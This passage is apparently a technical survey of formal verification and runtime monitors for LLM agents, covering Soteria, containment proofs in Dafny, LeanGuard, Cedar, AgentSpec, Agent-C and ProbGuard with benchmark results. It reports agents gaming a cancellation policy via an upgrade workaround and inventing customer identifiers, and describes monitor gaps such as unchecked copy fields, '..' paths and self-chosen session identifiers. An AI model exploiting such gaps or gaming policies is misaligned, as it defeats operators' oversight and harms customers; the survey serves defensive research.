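Soteria then generates three kinds of proof obligation and passes them to Dafny, a program verifier that uses the Z3 solver.

**Preconditions.** Every call must meet its tool's precondition P, so for each transition the solver has to show that

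Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v).

For the cancellation call, Σ(DO_CANCEL) must imply whatever cancel_reservation requires of "rid" and "reason". For example, if the tool requires an existing reservation, the postcondition of the earlier lookup can supply that fact.

**Progress.** The plan must not get stuck. Each non-terminal state has to be reachable, so Σ(s) must be satisfiable. Where a state has several guards g₁, …, gₙ, at least one must always be true:

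Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

At CHECK_RULES the guards are hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24, which cover every number. If the model had written hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, the solver could have returned hrs = 24 as a counterexample. Soteria also rejects plans with loops, so a plan that never gets stuck must reach an end state, provided its tools return results.

**Policy compliance.** The symbolic state describes the plan's variables but does not record which calls produced them, so Soteria adds bookkeeping that exists only for the proof. A counter numbers the calls, and each tool that a policy mentions has a log with the number, arguments and result of every call to it. A phrase such as "for every call to cancel_reservation" then refers to every entry in that tool's log, and "comes before" becomes a comparison of two call numbers. The policy becomes a formula that must be true at every end state.

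The faulty plan satisfies the precondition and progress obligations. On the path to DONE, it makes the lookup as call 0, computes the booking's age as call 1 and cancels as call 2, which leaves these logs:

cancel_reservation: one entry (call 2, rid, reason, res)

check_no_flown: no entries

The policy requires an earlier entry in the second log with the same reservation number and the result "true". No such entry exists, so the obligation fails. The obligation at NOT_PERMITTED succeeds because the plan has cancelled nothing on that path. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed policy to the model.

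The repaired plan has an extra state after the lookup:

```
CHECK_FLOWN:  ok := check_no_flown(rid)                 → CHECK_AGE
```

The plan must also test this call's answer, because the policy requires "true" and a solver can assign "false" unless the plan excludes it. For example, the guard before the cancellation can be changed to "ok and hrs ≤ 24". The check is now call 1 and the cancellation is call 3. Both have the same reservation number, and the symbolic state on this path contains ok = true, so the obligation is valid for every booking. The rule sets no time limit between the two calls, so a plan would still comply if the customer's first flight departed just after the check.

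### Where a value came from

Some policies concern the source of a value. In the paper's example, a refund must be based on the reservation's own data, not on a number the model made up. Soteria checks this with a provenance map, which tags each variable with the tools whose results contributed to it. A variable that holds a tool's result gets that tool's tag, a calculated variable gets the tags of all the variables in the calculation, and a constant gets none. If a plan sets "amount" to 80% of the price in "resv", the refund passes because the amount has the get_reservation tag, but if the plan sets it to 500, the refund fails because the tag is missing.

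This works like taint tracking, except that the policy requires a source instead of forbidding one. The map does not record implicit flows, such as a branch that sets the amount to 500 only if the price is 500. Missing such a flow could leak secret data in FIDES, but it only makes Soteria reject a plan that may be harmless.

The provenance map identifies the tool a value came from but not the particular call. If a plan looks up two reservations and refunds the first using the price of the second, the refund has the required tag and passes. A refund of ten times the right price would also pass, because the rule covers only where the amount came from. None of the 98 policies in the evaluation uses the map, since they express dependencies by comparing the inputs and outputs of calls. The experiments therefore do not show how well the map works.

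### Smaller plans, and steps that need judgement

A customer may ask for a cancellation and a refund in the same message. Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures like these, each verified in advance and described by a contract. The model writes a short parent plan that calls the sub-plans as if they were tools. The verifier checks that each sub-plan's precondition is true at the point of the call, then assumes its postcondition without examining its steps. The parent plan must also specify what happens if a sub-plan rejects the request.

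With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8. Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything as a single plan. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%. Most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which the model could correct, whereas without sub-plans it kept breaking policies in ways that required a redesign.

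Other steps, such as choosing a suitable flight from a list, cannot be written as formulas. A plan can leave such a step to a language model and state a condition that the answer must meet, for example that the list of chosen flights is not empty and each flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes that the answer meets this condition, and Soteria tests the answer during the run. If answers fail the test too many times, execution stops.

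### The model that carries out the plan

In Meijer's design, an interpreter runs the verified workflow. Soteria instead normally gives the plan to a language model as a flowchart of the remaining steps, and the model decides which tool to call next. The model may depart from the plan, so a proof about the plan does not by itself guarantee anything about the run. A runtime monitor checks every proposed call against the same policies and blocks any that would break one. The monitor also covers runs where no plan passed verification within the retry limit, because Soteria then continues with the best partly verified plan.

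There is also a strict mode that allows only the calls in a fully verified plan. It can block harmless calls. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup.

The normal mode lacks some of the protection in Meijer's design. The model reads tool results while it chooses calls, and in a conversation it writes a new plan after each message from the user. Hostile text in a result could therefore influence later calls, as long as those calls satisfy the policies.

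### Results on 207 tasks

The researchers tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve longer work with files, documents and terminals. They compared it with an unprotected agent, which had the policies only in its prompt, and with agents guarded by NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC). NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and ABC check calls against formal rules. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any policy. The table gives the success rates of Soteria and the best of the other four agents in each case.

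| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

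Soteria broke no policy in any of these runs. No other agent followed all the policies in more than 93% of the tasks on any benchmark.

On the customer-service tasks, Soteria completed at least as many tasks as the others, even when policy compliance isn't counted. Much of this advantage seems to come from having a definite plan. In the retail tasks that required changing an order, the unprotected Opus agent called the right tool only 57% of the time, while with Soteria it always did. Without Soteria, it often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human.

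The Toolathlon results do not support the paper's conclusion that an agent can be made safer without becoming less useful. With Opus, the unprotected agent completed 30.2% of the tasks and Soteria completed 18.6%. With Haiku, the rates were 16.3% and 9.3%. Soteria scores higher in the table because the other agents broke policies in most of the tasks they completed. The most common violations were writing a file without first looking at the folder and not reading the file back.

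Soteria's lead also depends on the number of planning attempts. The main results come from one run of each task with up to eight retries. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and three retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks on average and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still broke no policies, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run.

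Planning made conversations more expensive, because each message from the user required a new plan. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents on average, compared with 3.1 cents for the unprotected agent, and with Opus it cost 80 cents instead of 32. Writing the plan typically added 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and at most 8 seconds. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and on these Soteria cost less than the unprotected agent with all four models. With Opus, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents.

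### Verified plans still left violations

To measure what each part contributed, the researchers added the parts one at a time and ran the airline tasks with two models.

| Version | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan, unverified | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
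| With verification and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With runtime monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plans removed only three violations with each model. Even with sub-plans, 12 violations remained with one model and 22 with the other, and the runtime monitor eliminated them. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once it had sub-plans, so most of its remaining violations probably occurred when it departed from a correct plan.

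The researchers did not test their monitor without a plan, so the experiment does not show how much the verified plan adds to the monitor. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which enforced a translation of the same policies without a plan. It succeeded in 50% of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini, but it also let some violations through, so the missing plan is not the only difference.

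Planning ahead has a clearer advantage for liveness properties, which a monitor cannot enforce by refusing calls. Two of the Toolathlon policies require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. The plan verifier can require that read on every path that ends successfully. A monitor can enforce all of the other 96 policies by refusing calls.

### What "100% conformance" is relative to

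The figure means that no run broke any of the 98 formulas or any tool's precondition. The monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so a correctly built monitor should always score 100% on the 96 policies that a refusal can enforce. Writing the formulas took a few hours per benchmark, with a language model producing the first draft. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

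The formulas do not cover what the agent tells a customer. They apply to all customers alike and do not include what a particular customer asked for. An agent that cancelled the wrong reservation would conform to the formulas if it had first made the required checks on that reservation. Soteria has no equivalent of the frame condition in Meijer's example, which protects every file the user did not mention. Soteria does not prove that the agent did the right task; the benchmark measures that afterwards.

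Some formulas are also much weaker than their purpose requires. The Toolathlon rules for sending email require only a subject, a body and an "@" in the recipient's address, so a summary sent to Michelle's attacker would pass. In one airline task, the unprotected agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The agent received full marks on the benchmark, although the researchers say the airline's policy does not permit this workaround. It broke the formal rules only because it skipped the required checks. If it had looked up the upgraded reservation again and confirmed that no flight had been flown, the cancellation would have satisfied both of Soteria's cancellation rules.

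## Can the software around the model be proved safe whatever the model does?

Soteria's agents stopped breaking policies only when a runtime monitor checked every call. A bug in such a monitor could let a forbidden call through even if the plan was correct. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) therefore try to prove the containment layer correct without proving anything about the model. This layer is the program that receives the model's outputs and turns them into effects. They compare it to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what made the pressure rise.

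### A model that can return anything

Moon and Varshney, like Soteria, use the program verifier Dafny. They declare the model as a method that returns a value of type Action but has no body. Because Dafny has no code to examine, it accepts a proof about the containment layer only if the proof holds for every value of that type. Verification researchers call such an unconstrained value "havoc".

The Action type lists everything the layer lets an agent request, such as reading a file or calling a tool. No model can return anything else, so one proof covers every model. The proof also covers random sampling, because it allows for every sequence of actions a model could sample. The proofs about LLMbda and ELBA make a similar assumption, but in those the model writes whole programs instead of only picking actions.

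### From a simple model to the real code

A containment layer has many details that don't matter for safety. Moon and Varshney use a technique called refinement. They first prove that a simple abstract model of the layer satisfies the policy, then show that the implementation follows that model step by step.

Both descriptions are labelled transition systems. Such a system is a tuple (S, A, E, s⁰, →), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, E the set of boundary events and s⁰ the initial state. A boundary event describes what the layer does to the outside world. The arrow gives the possible steps:

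s –a/e→ s′

means that action a in state s can produce event e and lead to state s′. Every action must have at least one possible step in every state. If the layer refuses an action, the step produces an event with no outside effect.

A policy is a condition on single steps. Let the abstract model have states s, events e and the policy Π(s, a, e, s′), and let the implementation have states t, events f and the policy Φ(t, a, f, t′). The implementation refines the abstract model if one can relate their states and their events so that three conditions hold:

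- **Initial states:** s⁰ and t⁰ are related.
- **Steps:** if s and t are related and the implementation can take the step t –a/f→ t′, then the abstract model can take a step s –a/e→ s′ with the same action, where s′ is related to t′ and e to f.
- **Safety:** for every such pair of steps, Π(s, a, e, s′) ⇒ Φ(t, a, f, t′).

The soundness theorem assumes that the abstract model satisfies Π at every step for every sequence of actions, and that the implementation refines that model. If both assumptions hold, the implementation satisfies Φ at every step, whatever chooses the actions.

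The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. Any run of the implementation starts in a state related to the abstract initial state, so its first step has a matching abstract step with the same action. The states after that step are again related, so the second step also has a match, and so on. These matching steps form an abstract run with exactly the actions the model chose. Every abstract run satisfies Π, and by the safety condition, Π implies Φ at each step.

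### A mail assistant with two actions

Suppose Michelle's assistant has only the actions read(m), which fetches message m, and send(r, b), which sends text b to recipient r. The set of permitted recipients is P = {Michelle, manager}.

The state of the abstract model is the set W of people who have received mail, which starts empty. The model has three kinds of step:

read(m): event fetched(m), and W stays the same

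send(r, b) with r ∈ P: event mailed(r), and W gains r

send(r, b) with r ∉ P: event none, and W stays the same

The policy Π requires r ∈ P for every event mailed(r). Only one kind of step produces that event, and it can occur only if r ∈ P, so Π holds for every sequence of actions.

The implementation looks up each recipient in a stored list of the addresses in P. If it finds the address, it passes the message to the mail server and adds the message to a log, which gives the event sent(r, b) for recipient r and text b. W is related to the log if W contains exactly the recipients in the log, and mailed(r) is related to sent(r, b) for any b. Every other event is related to itself. Φ is the condition that if the event is sent(r, b), then r ∈ P.

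Now the attacker's notice takes over the model, which reads message 5, tries to send the attacker a summary, and then sends one to the manager:

| Action | Implementation's event | Recipients in the log | Abstract event | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read(5) | fetched(5) | none | fetched(5) | ∅ |
| send(attacker, summary) | none | none | none | ∅ |
| send(manager, summary) | sent(manager, summary) | manager | mailed(manager) | {manager} |

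The proof never looks at this particular run. It checks the three kinds of step for all values of m, r and b.

Suppose a programmer later adds a copy field c to the sending action but still checks only r. The model can then address a summary to the manager and copy in the attacker. If the implementation's event records c and Φ requires both recipients to be in P, the safety condition fails and Dafny rejects the proof, because the abstract policy accepts mailed(manager) but the implementation's policy does not accept the copy to the attacker. If the programmer also forgot to add c to the event, Φ could not refer to c, so the proof would succeed and the attacker would get the summary.

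### Is every effect behind the boundary?

The forgotten copy field violates the theorem's assumption that the modelled events describe the real effects faithfully. The theorem also assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the typed interface. The theorem does not cover an agent that can also call Python functions directly or open a network connection.

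An interface can be complete in theory and still give almost no protection. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", its argument can be an entire program, and enforcing a policy on actions and arguments would require predicting what that program does. Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee depends mainly on how narrow the interface is. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that blocks any tool whose effects it cannot model. Such tools, including general shell commands, accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped during simulated attacks.

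It is easier to ensure that every action is checked when the runtime gives scripts no access to the host by default. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, which runs scripts in a language with no built-in access to the host. A script can reach the host only through operations that Rex supplies, and Rex checks each call against a policy. The policy can let an administrator's script read a log or restart a service without giving it a general shell.

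The trusted base also includes the policy, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that parses the model's text into an Action. The proof does not cover timing, concurrency or faults in the operating system and hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified layer inside an ordinary sandbox to limit the damage if something below the layer fails. Sandboxes have flaws as well. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel bug that let programs gain higher privileges, went unnoticed for nearly ten years.

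### Harm through permitted actions

Φ is a rule about recipients, so it allows a false summary to go to the manager. A policy could limit the price and supplier of a purchase but could not determine whether the purchase was wise. Moon and Varshney's method covers only properties of actions, events and states, which excludes truthfulness and deception.

LeanGuard's monitor checks an agent's tool calls but not its replies, which can still cause harm. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks that caused harm through the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. In the medical tests, five kinds of direct attack still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time with LeanGuard. They included manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring a patient's allergies, neither of which needs a forbidden tool call.

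### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which an agent is a graph of steps. After each step, a dispatch loop uses the resulting action to select the next one. They verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action and a policy with three rules:

- The agent may read only files under a given workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on a fixed list.
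- It may not exceed a maximum number of steps.

The proof covers a Dafny version of the loop, which the compiler turns into Python, but not PocketFlow's original Python code. The researchers also ran the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

The file rule shows how much a policy's wording matters. The published theorem requires every path to start with the workspace's path. If the check only compares text, "/work/../secrets" passes because it starts with "/work", although ".." means the parent folder, so the path leads outside the workspace. The containment layer would then need to resolve paths before the check, as ELBA does.

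Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and proofs and repaired the proofs that failed. A model with access to the implementation might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, and proving that the code meets it would be easy but worthless. The step that writes the safety property therefore receives only the interface and a template of properties. A later step has access to the code but cannot change the property.

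Each specification must then pass three tests, which Moon and Varshney call gates. First, it must parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Second, the system removes the content of the proof, leaving little more than empty lemmas, and Dafny must reject the result. If Dafny accepted it, that would mean the specification requires almost nothing. Third, a model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and Dafny must reject that version too.

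The researchers ran this process on two small agents, with and without the restriction on what the property-writing step could see. Dafny proved every obligation in all four runs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

One of the four proofs did not check which documents an agent read. The second agent retrieves documents, and its sensitive action is to read a document from an approved list. The template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. With the restriction in place, the model recorded document reads in the tool-call field, so the rule about approved tools covered them. Without the restriction, the model left the field empty because it did not fit. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the list" was then true because there were no recorded calls. This specification passed all three gates because they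 test the proof's general structure, not whether each safety rule applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every rule applies to something in at least one reachable state.

Their experiment shows that current models can produce such proofs for a very small framework. The researchers have not yet tried a larger one such as LangChain, where an interface may have dozens of actions.

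### Proving a monitor for any policy

The PocketFlow proof is about three particular rules. LeanGuard's theorem instead covers every policy that a developer can write in its policy language. A policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids, which can refer to the current data and to earlier calls. LeanGuard allows a call exactly when

at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no check ended in an error.

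Sankar and colleagues defined the language separately in temporal logic and proved in Lean that whenever the monitor returns "allow", the call satisfies that definition. Without this guarantee, missing data could lead the monitor to allow a call it should block. For example, it might treat "the order is not cancelled" as true when the order's status is missing.

LeanGuard also takes its facts from the application's database rather than the model. The monitor ignores an injected note that the customer has approved an exchange, and checks the database for a recorded confirmation of that exact exchange. The software that reads the database remains in the trusted base.

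When five Qwen models ran unprotected on τ²-bench, at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids took effect. In two sets of runs with LeanGuard, the models proposed 1,613 forbidden calls, and the monitor blocked all of them before they ran. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The drop in successful attacks exaggerates the protection an ordinary deployment would get, because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything.

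### What Amazon proves about its policy engine

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered a commercial monitor of this kind since March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to its tools and checks each one against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language. The gateway allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

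*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the Cedar policy language written in Lean. The developers proved, among other things, that in this model a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", the order of the policies makes no difference, and evaluation always ends. The engine that decides real requests is a separate program in Rust. The developers test it every day by comparing its answers with the Lean model's on millions of random inputs.

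Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed another 21. The tests missed others, including one in how the Rust engine handled the "in" operation, which policies use to check whether someone belongs to a group. The developers fixed that bug, but a proof about the Lean model could not have ruled it out. They chose not to deploy the Lean code because few programmers know Lean and the C code that Lean generates is hard to debug. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) made the opposite choice in *Agenra*, using compiled Lean code to check each call in a research system. They still have to trust the Python code that passes calls to the Lean code.

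Cedar's other formal component analyses policies before anyone uses them. A compiler turns policies into logical formulas, and a solver looks for a request that two versions would treat differently. In an experiment in *Cedar* (2024), this took 75.1 milliseconds on average. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent may give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except on limited editions. An administrator narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive, although the extra condition makes it look stricter, because it now allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items. The analysis does not determine whether the administrator intended this.

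According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, Lean proofs show that the compiler is sound and complete, so the solver neither misses a difference nor reports a false one. AWS also says the results exactly match how policies behave in production, but the proofs alone don't establish this because only testing connects the Lean model to the Rust engine.

The discount policy also depends on information from the model. The customer's status comes from a signed login token, but the number of items is an argument in the model's call. A hijacked model could pass 50 items for an order of three, and the policy would allow the discount unless the discount tool checked the order. LeanGuard addresses this gap by using database records.

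Google offers a similar analysis for its own policy language, CEL. In an example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), a policy allows ports 80 and 443 on production systems, and an agent rewrites it without the necessary brackets. The solver finds that the new version allows port 443 everywhere. CEL policies can call custom functions that the solver has no definition for, and if the answer depends on one, the tool reports "inconclusive". The tool examines nested data only to a depth the user sets.

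### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar considers each request separately, so it cannot express "get approval before selling" or "transfer at most $5,000 in total". In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis does not support these rules.

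Rules that depend on earlier calls are also easy to get wrong when calls overlap. Suppose a spending limit allows two transfers of $2,000 but not three, and an agent requests three at once. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has finished when the checks run. Adding up requested transfers instead would block the third. LeanGuard and Agenra avoid this problem by recording each call before its tool runs.

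Another gap in Dogwood's limits is that a caller gets a new count by starting a new session. *Temporal policies*, in AWS's product documentation, states that each limit applies to one session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. If an agent could choose its own identifier, it could reset its limits, so the software around it has to control that value.

Comparing two versions of a policy is harder when each permission can be used only a limited number of times. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete file A and file B once each. The monitor searches its permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission, so it can no longer delete B, which the task permits, but it can delete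 A a second time, which the task forbids.

Agenra checks such changes with a form of refinement. For every call the old policy allows, it tries to match the same call under the new policy while keeping the two policies' remaining permissions suitably related. In a test on 51 changes that the researchers wrote, it approved all 21 that preserved the permitted tasks and none of the 30 that did not. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time. Approval means only that no permitted task is lost, so raising a limit from one email to two passes, even though the old policy may have been meant to prevent the second email.

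### When a model takes part in the check

Some systems use formal proofs but still depend on a language model while the agent is running. *NOMOS* (2026) describes one called VeriGuard, which proves that its policy code meets a Hoare-style contract. But at each check, a language model decides which of the agent's data to pass to that code. The proof holds for any input, but the model can pass the wrong data, so the model becomes part of the trusted base.

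AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, a separate product from its tool gateway, translate the text of an agent's answer into logic and compare it with formal rules drawn from a document. AWS states that every verdict comes with a proof that users can inspect. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* reports "up to 99% verification accuracy" for text with an unambiguous translation. That figure is a measurement, unlike the theorems about Cedar. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof can still be about a statement the agent never made.

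## What happens to the task when an unsafe step is blocked?

A monitor that blocks a forbidden call prevents one harm, but the agent may still have a customer waiting or a job half done. Whether the agent can finish the task properly depends partly on how the monitor works.

### How a monitor follows a rule

Many monitors turn a rule into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, including an error state. Each tool call can move the automaton from one state to another. Before a call runs, the monitor checks which state it would lead to and blocks the call if that is the error state. Security researchers call an automaton used this way a security automaton.

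Suppose a shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. The automaton starts in the state "unconfirmed", and the table gives the state that follows each event.

| Current state | Identity look-up succeeds | Agent opens an order | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | Confirmed | Error | Unconfirmed |
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |

If the agent's first call tries to open an order, the monitor blocks the call and the state stays "unconfirmed". The agent can then look up the customer and try again. The monitor doesn't need a record of the conversation because the current state contains all the past information this rule depends on.

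The rule still lets a customer who has confirmed their own identity ask for somebody else's order. To prevent this, the monitor must compare the order's owner with the confirmed customer, which a small table cannot do because it cannot list every customer. Monitors for such rules, including Soteria's, keep a record of earlier calls and evaluate a formula over it.

### Why a monitor cannot force a later step

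The identity rule is a safety property in Lamport's sense. Every violation happens at a particular call, and the monitor can detect it from that call and what came before. The rule "after opening a file, close it" is not a safety property, because no single call breaks it and the agent could still close the file later.

Adding a deadline to a rule that requires an action turns it into a safety property. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for traffic laws, such as a rule that a car must start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. Its automaton leaves an idle state when both conditions hold, then counts down through a series of waiting states. If the car moves in time, the automaton returns to idle. Otherwise it enters a violation state and stays there.

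The automaton can detect this violation but cannot prevent it by blocking a call, because the car breaks the rule by doing nothing.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that accepts rules without deadlines, such as a rule that an opened file must eventually be closed. Before each call, a solver checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy all the rules. While a file is open, the agent could still close it later, so it may go on with other work. If the model tries to end the task without closing the file, the check fails and Agent-C ends the run with an error marker. The paper's theorem about complete runs covers only those that end with the "safe" marker. The solver can also find a continuation that the agent can't carry out, for example because the tool that closes files is broken.

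### Trigger rules, and rules checked while the model writes

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a simpler rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response:

```
trigger  Transfer
check    not is_to_family_member
enforce  user_inspection
```

For example, if a user regularly sends money to his son Bob, a rule can let those payments through but ask the user before money goes to a new employee who is also called Bob. The other possible responses are to stop, run an action chosen in advance, or have the model reconsider. Each check is an ordinary program function, so a rule is only as reliable as the function that performs its check.

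In simulated household tasks, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous instruction in ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a test with risky programming requests, AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and the researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The checks took about one to three milliseconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how AgentSpec would handle hazards nobody has described.

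Agent-C checks a call while the model is still generating it. Its version of the identity rule also queries the shop's database to confirm that the order belongs to the customer. When a call fails, Agent-C discards it, makes the same choice less likely and lets the model continue from the point just before the call. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. With the small model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C completed 42.1% of retail tasks when the model continued from just before the failed call and 36.5% when Agent-C resent the prompt.

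Comparing such systems requires a measure that counts both safety and usefulness. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, use the safe success rate (SSR), the share of tasks that an agent finishes correctly without any violation. For n tasks, let cᵢ be 1 if the agent finished task i correctly and vᵢ be 1 if it broke a rule along the way. Both are otherwise 0. Then

SSR = (1/n) Σ cᵢ(1 − vᵢ).

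Kamath and colleagues report the same quantity as "utility". The table gives their results on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. DynaGuard is a monitor that uses a language model to judge each call.

| Model | Monitor | Runs without a violation | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
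| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

Agent-C's 100% applies only to the rules it enforces, as with Soteria. The last column is more informative. Agents finished more tasks safely with Agent-C than without a monitor, presumably because a blocked agent could still carry out the step it had skipped. Agent-C did not always do better than AgentSpec. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had the higher safe success rate, 38.7% against 35.8%, although about a fifth of its runs contained a violation.

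### Predicting a violation

Some violations need an earlier response. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the system waits to respond until the limit is about to expire, the robot may be at the front door with its arms full of groceries.

The monitor ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to compute the probability that the robot will stay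 safe from now on, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ.

Two responses to a blocked step were tested on household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini controlling the robot. One ends the task, and the other adds a warning to the model's prompt.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
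| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold nearly eliminated unsafe runs but also ended most of the tasks that would have finished without harm. A warning at the same threshold preserved four fifths of the completed tasks but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping.

In tests with a self-driving system, which does not use a language model, ProbGuard raised false alarms on 75% of the safe drives at θ = 0.5 and on all of them at θ = 0.7. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation.

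ProbGuard's statistical guarantee limits how far the estimated probability is likely to be from the true one, provided the chain describes the agent correctly and there are enough recorded runs. The guarantee requires between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the setting and how strong the guarantee is. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee did not apply to them.

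### The "verifier tax"

Sah and colleagues ran airline and retail tasks from τ-bench with two small open-weight models. In the simplest version, the model called tools directly. In two other versions, the same model also acted as a planner and a verifier that could reject a proposed call. The verifier was a prompted language model, not a formal monitor, and in the stricter version its prompt included policy rules. After three consecutive rejections, the last proposed call ran anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

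The verifier intercepted 94.1% of the forbidden calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail tasks, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The table compares the simplest version with the strictest.

| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | SSR, no verifier | All successes, with verifier | SSR, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
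| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rates were at least as low without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates. Most of the retail violations came from invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task in an account that nobody had confirmed was the customer's. An audit found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

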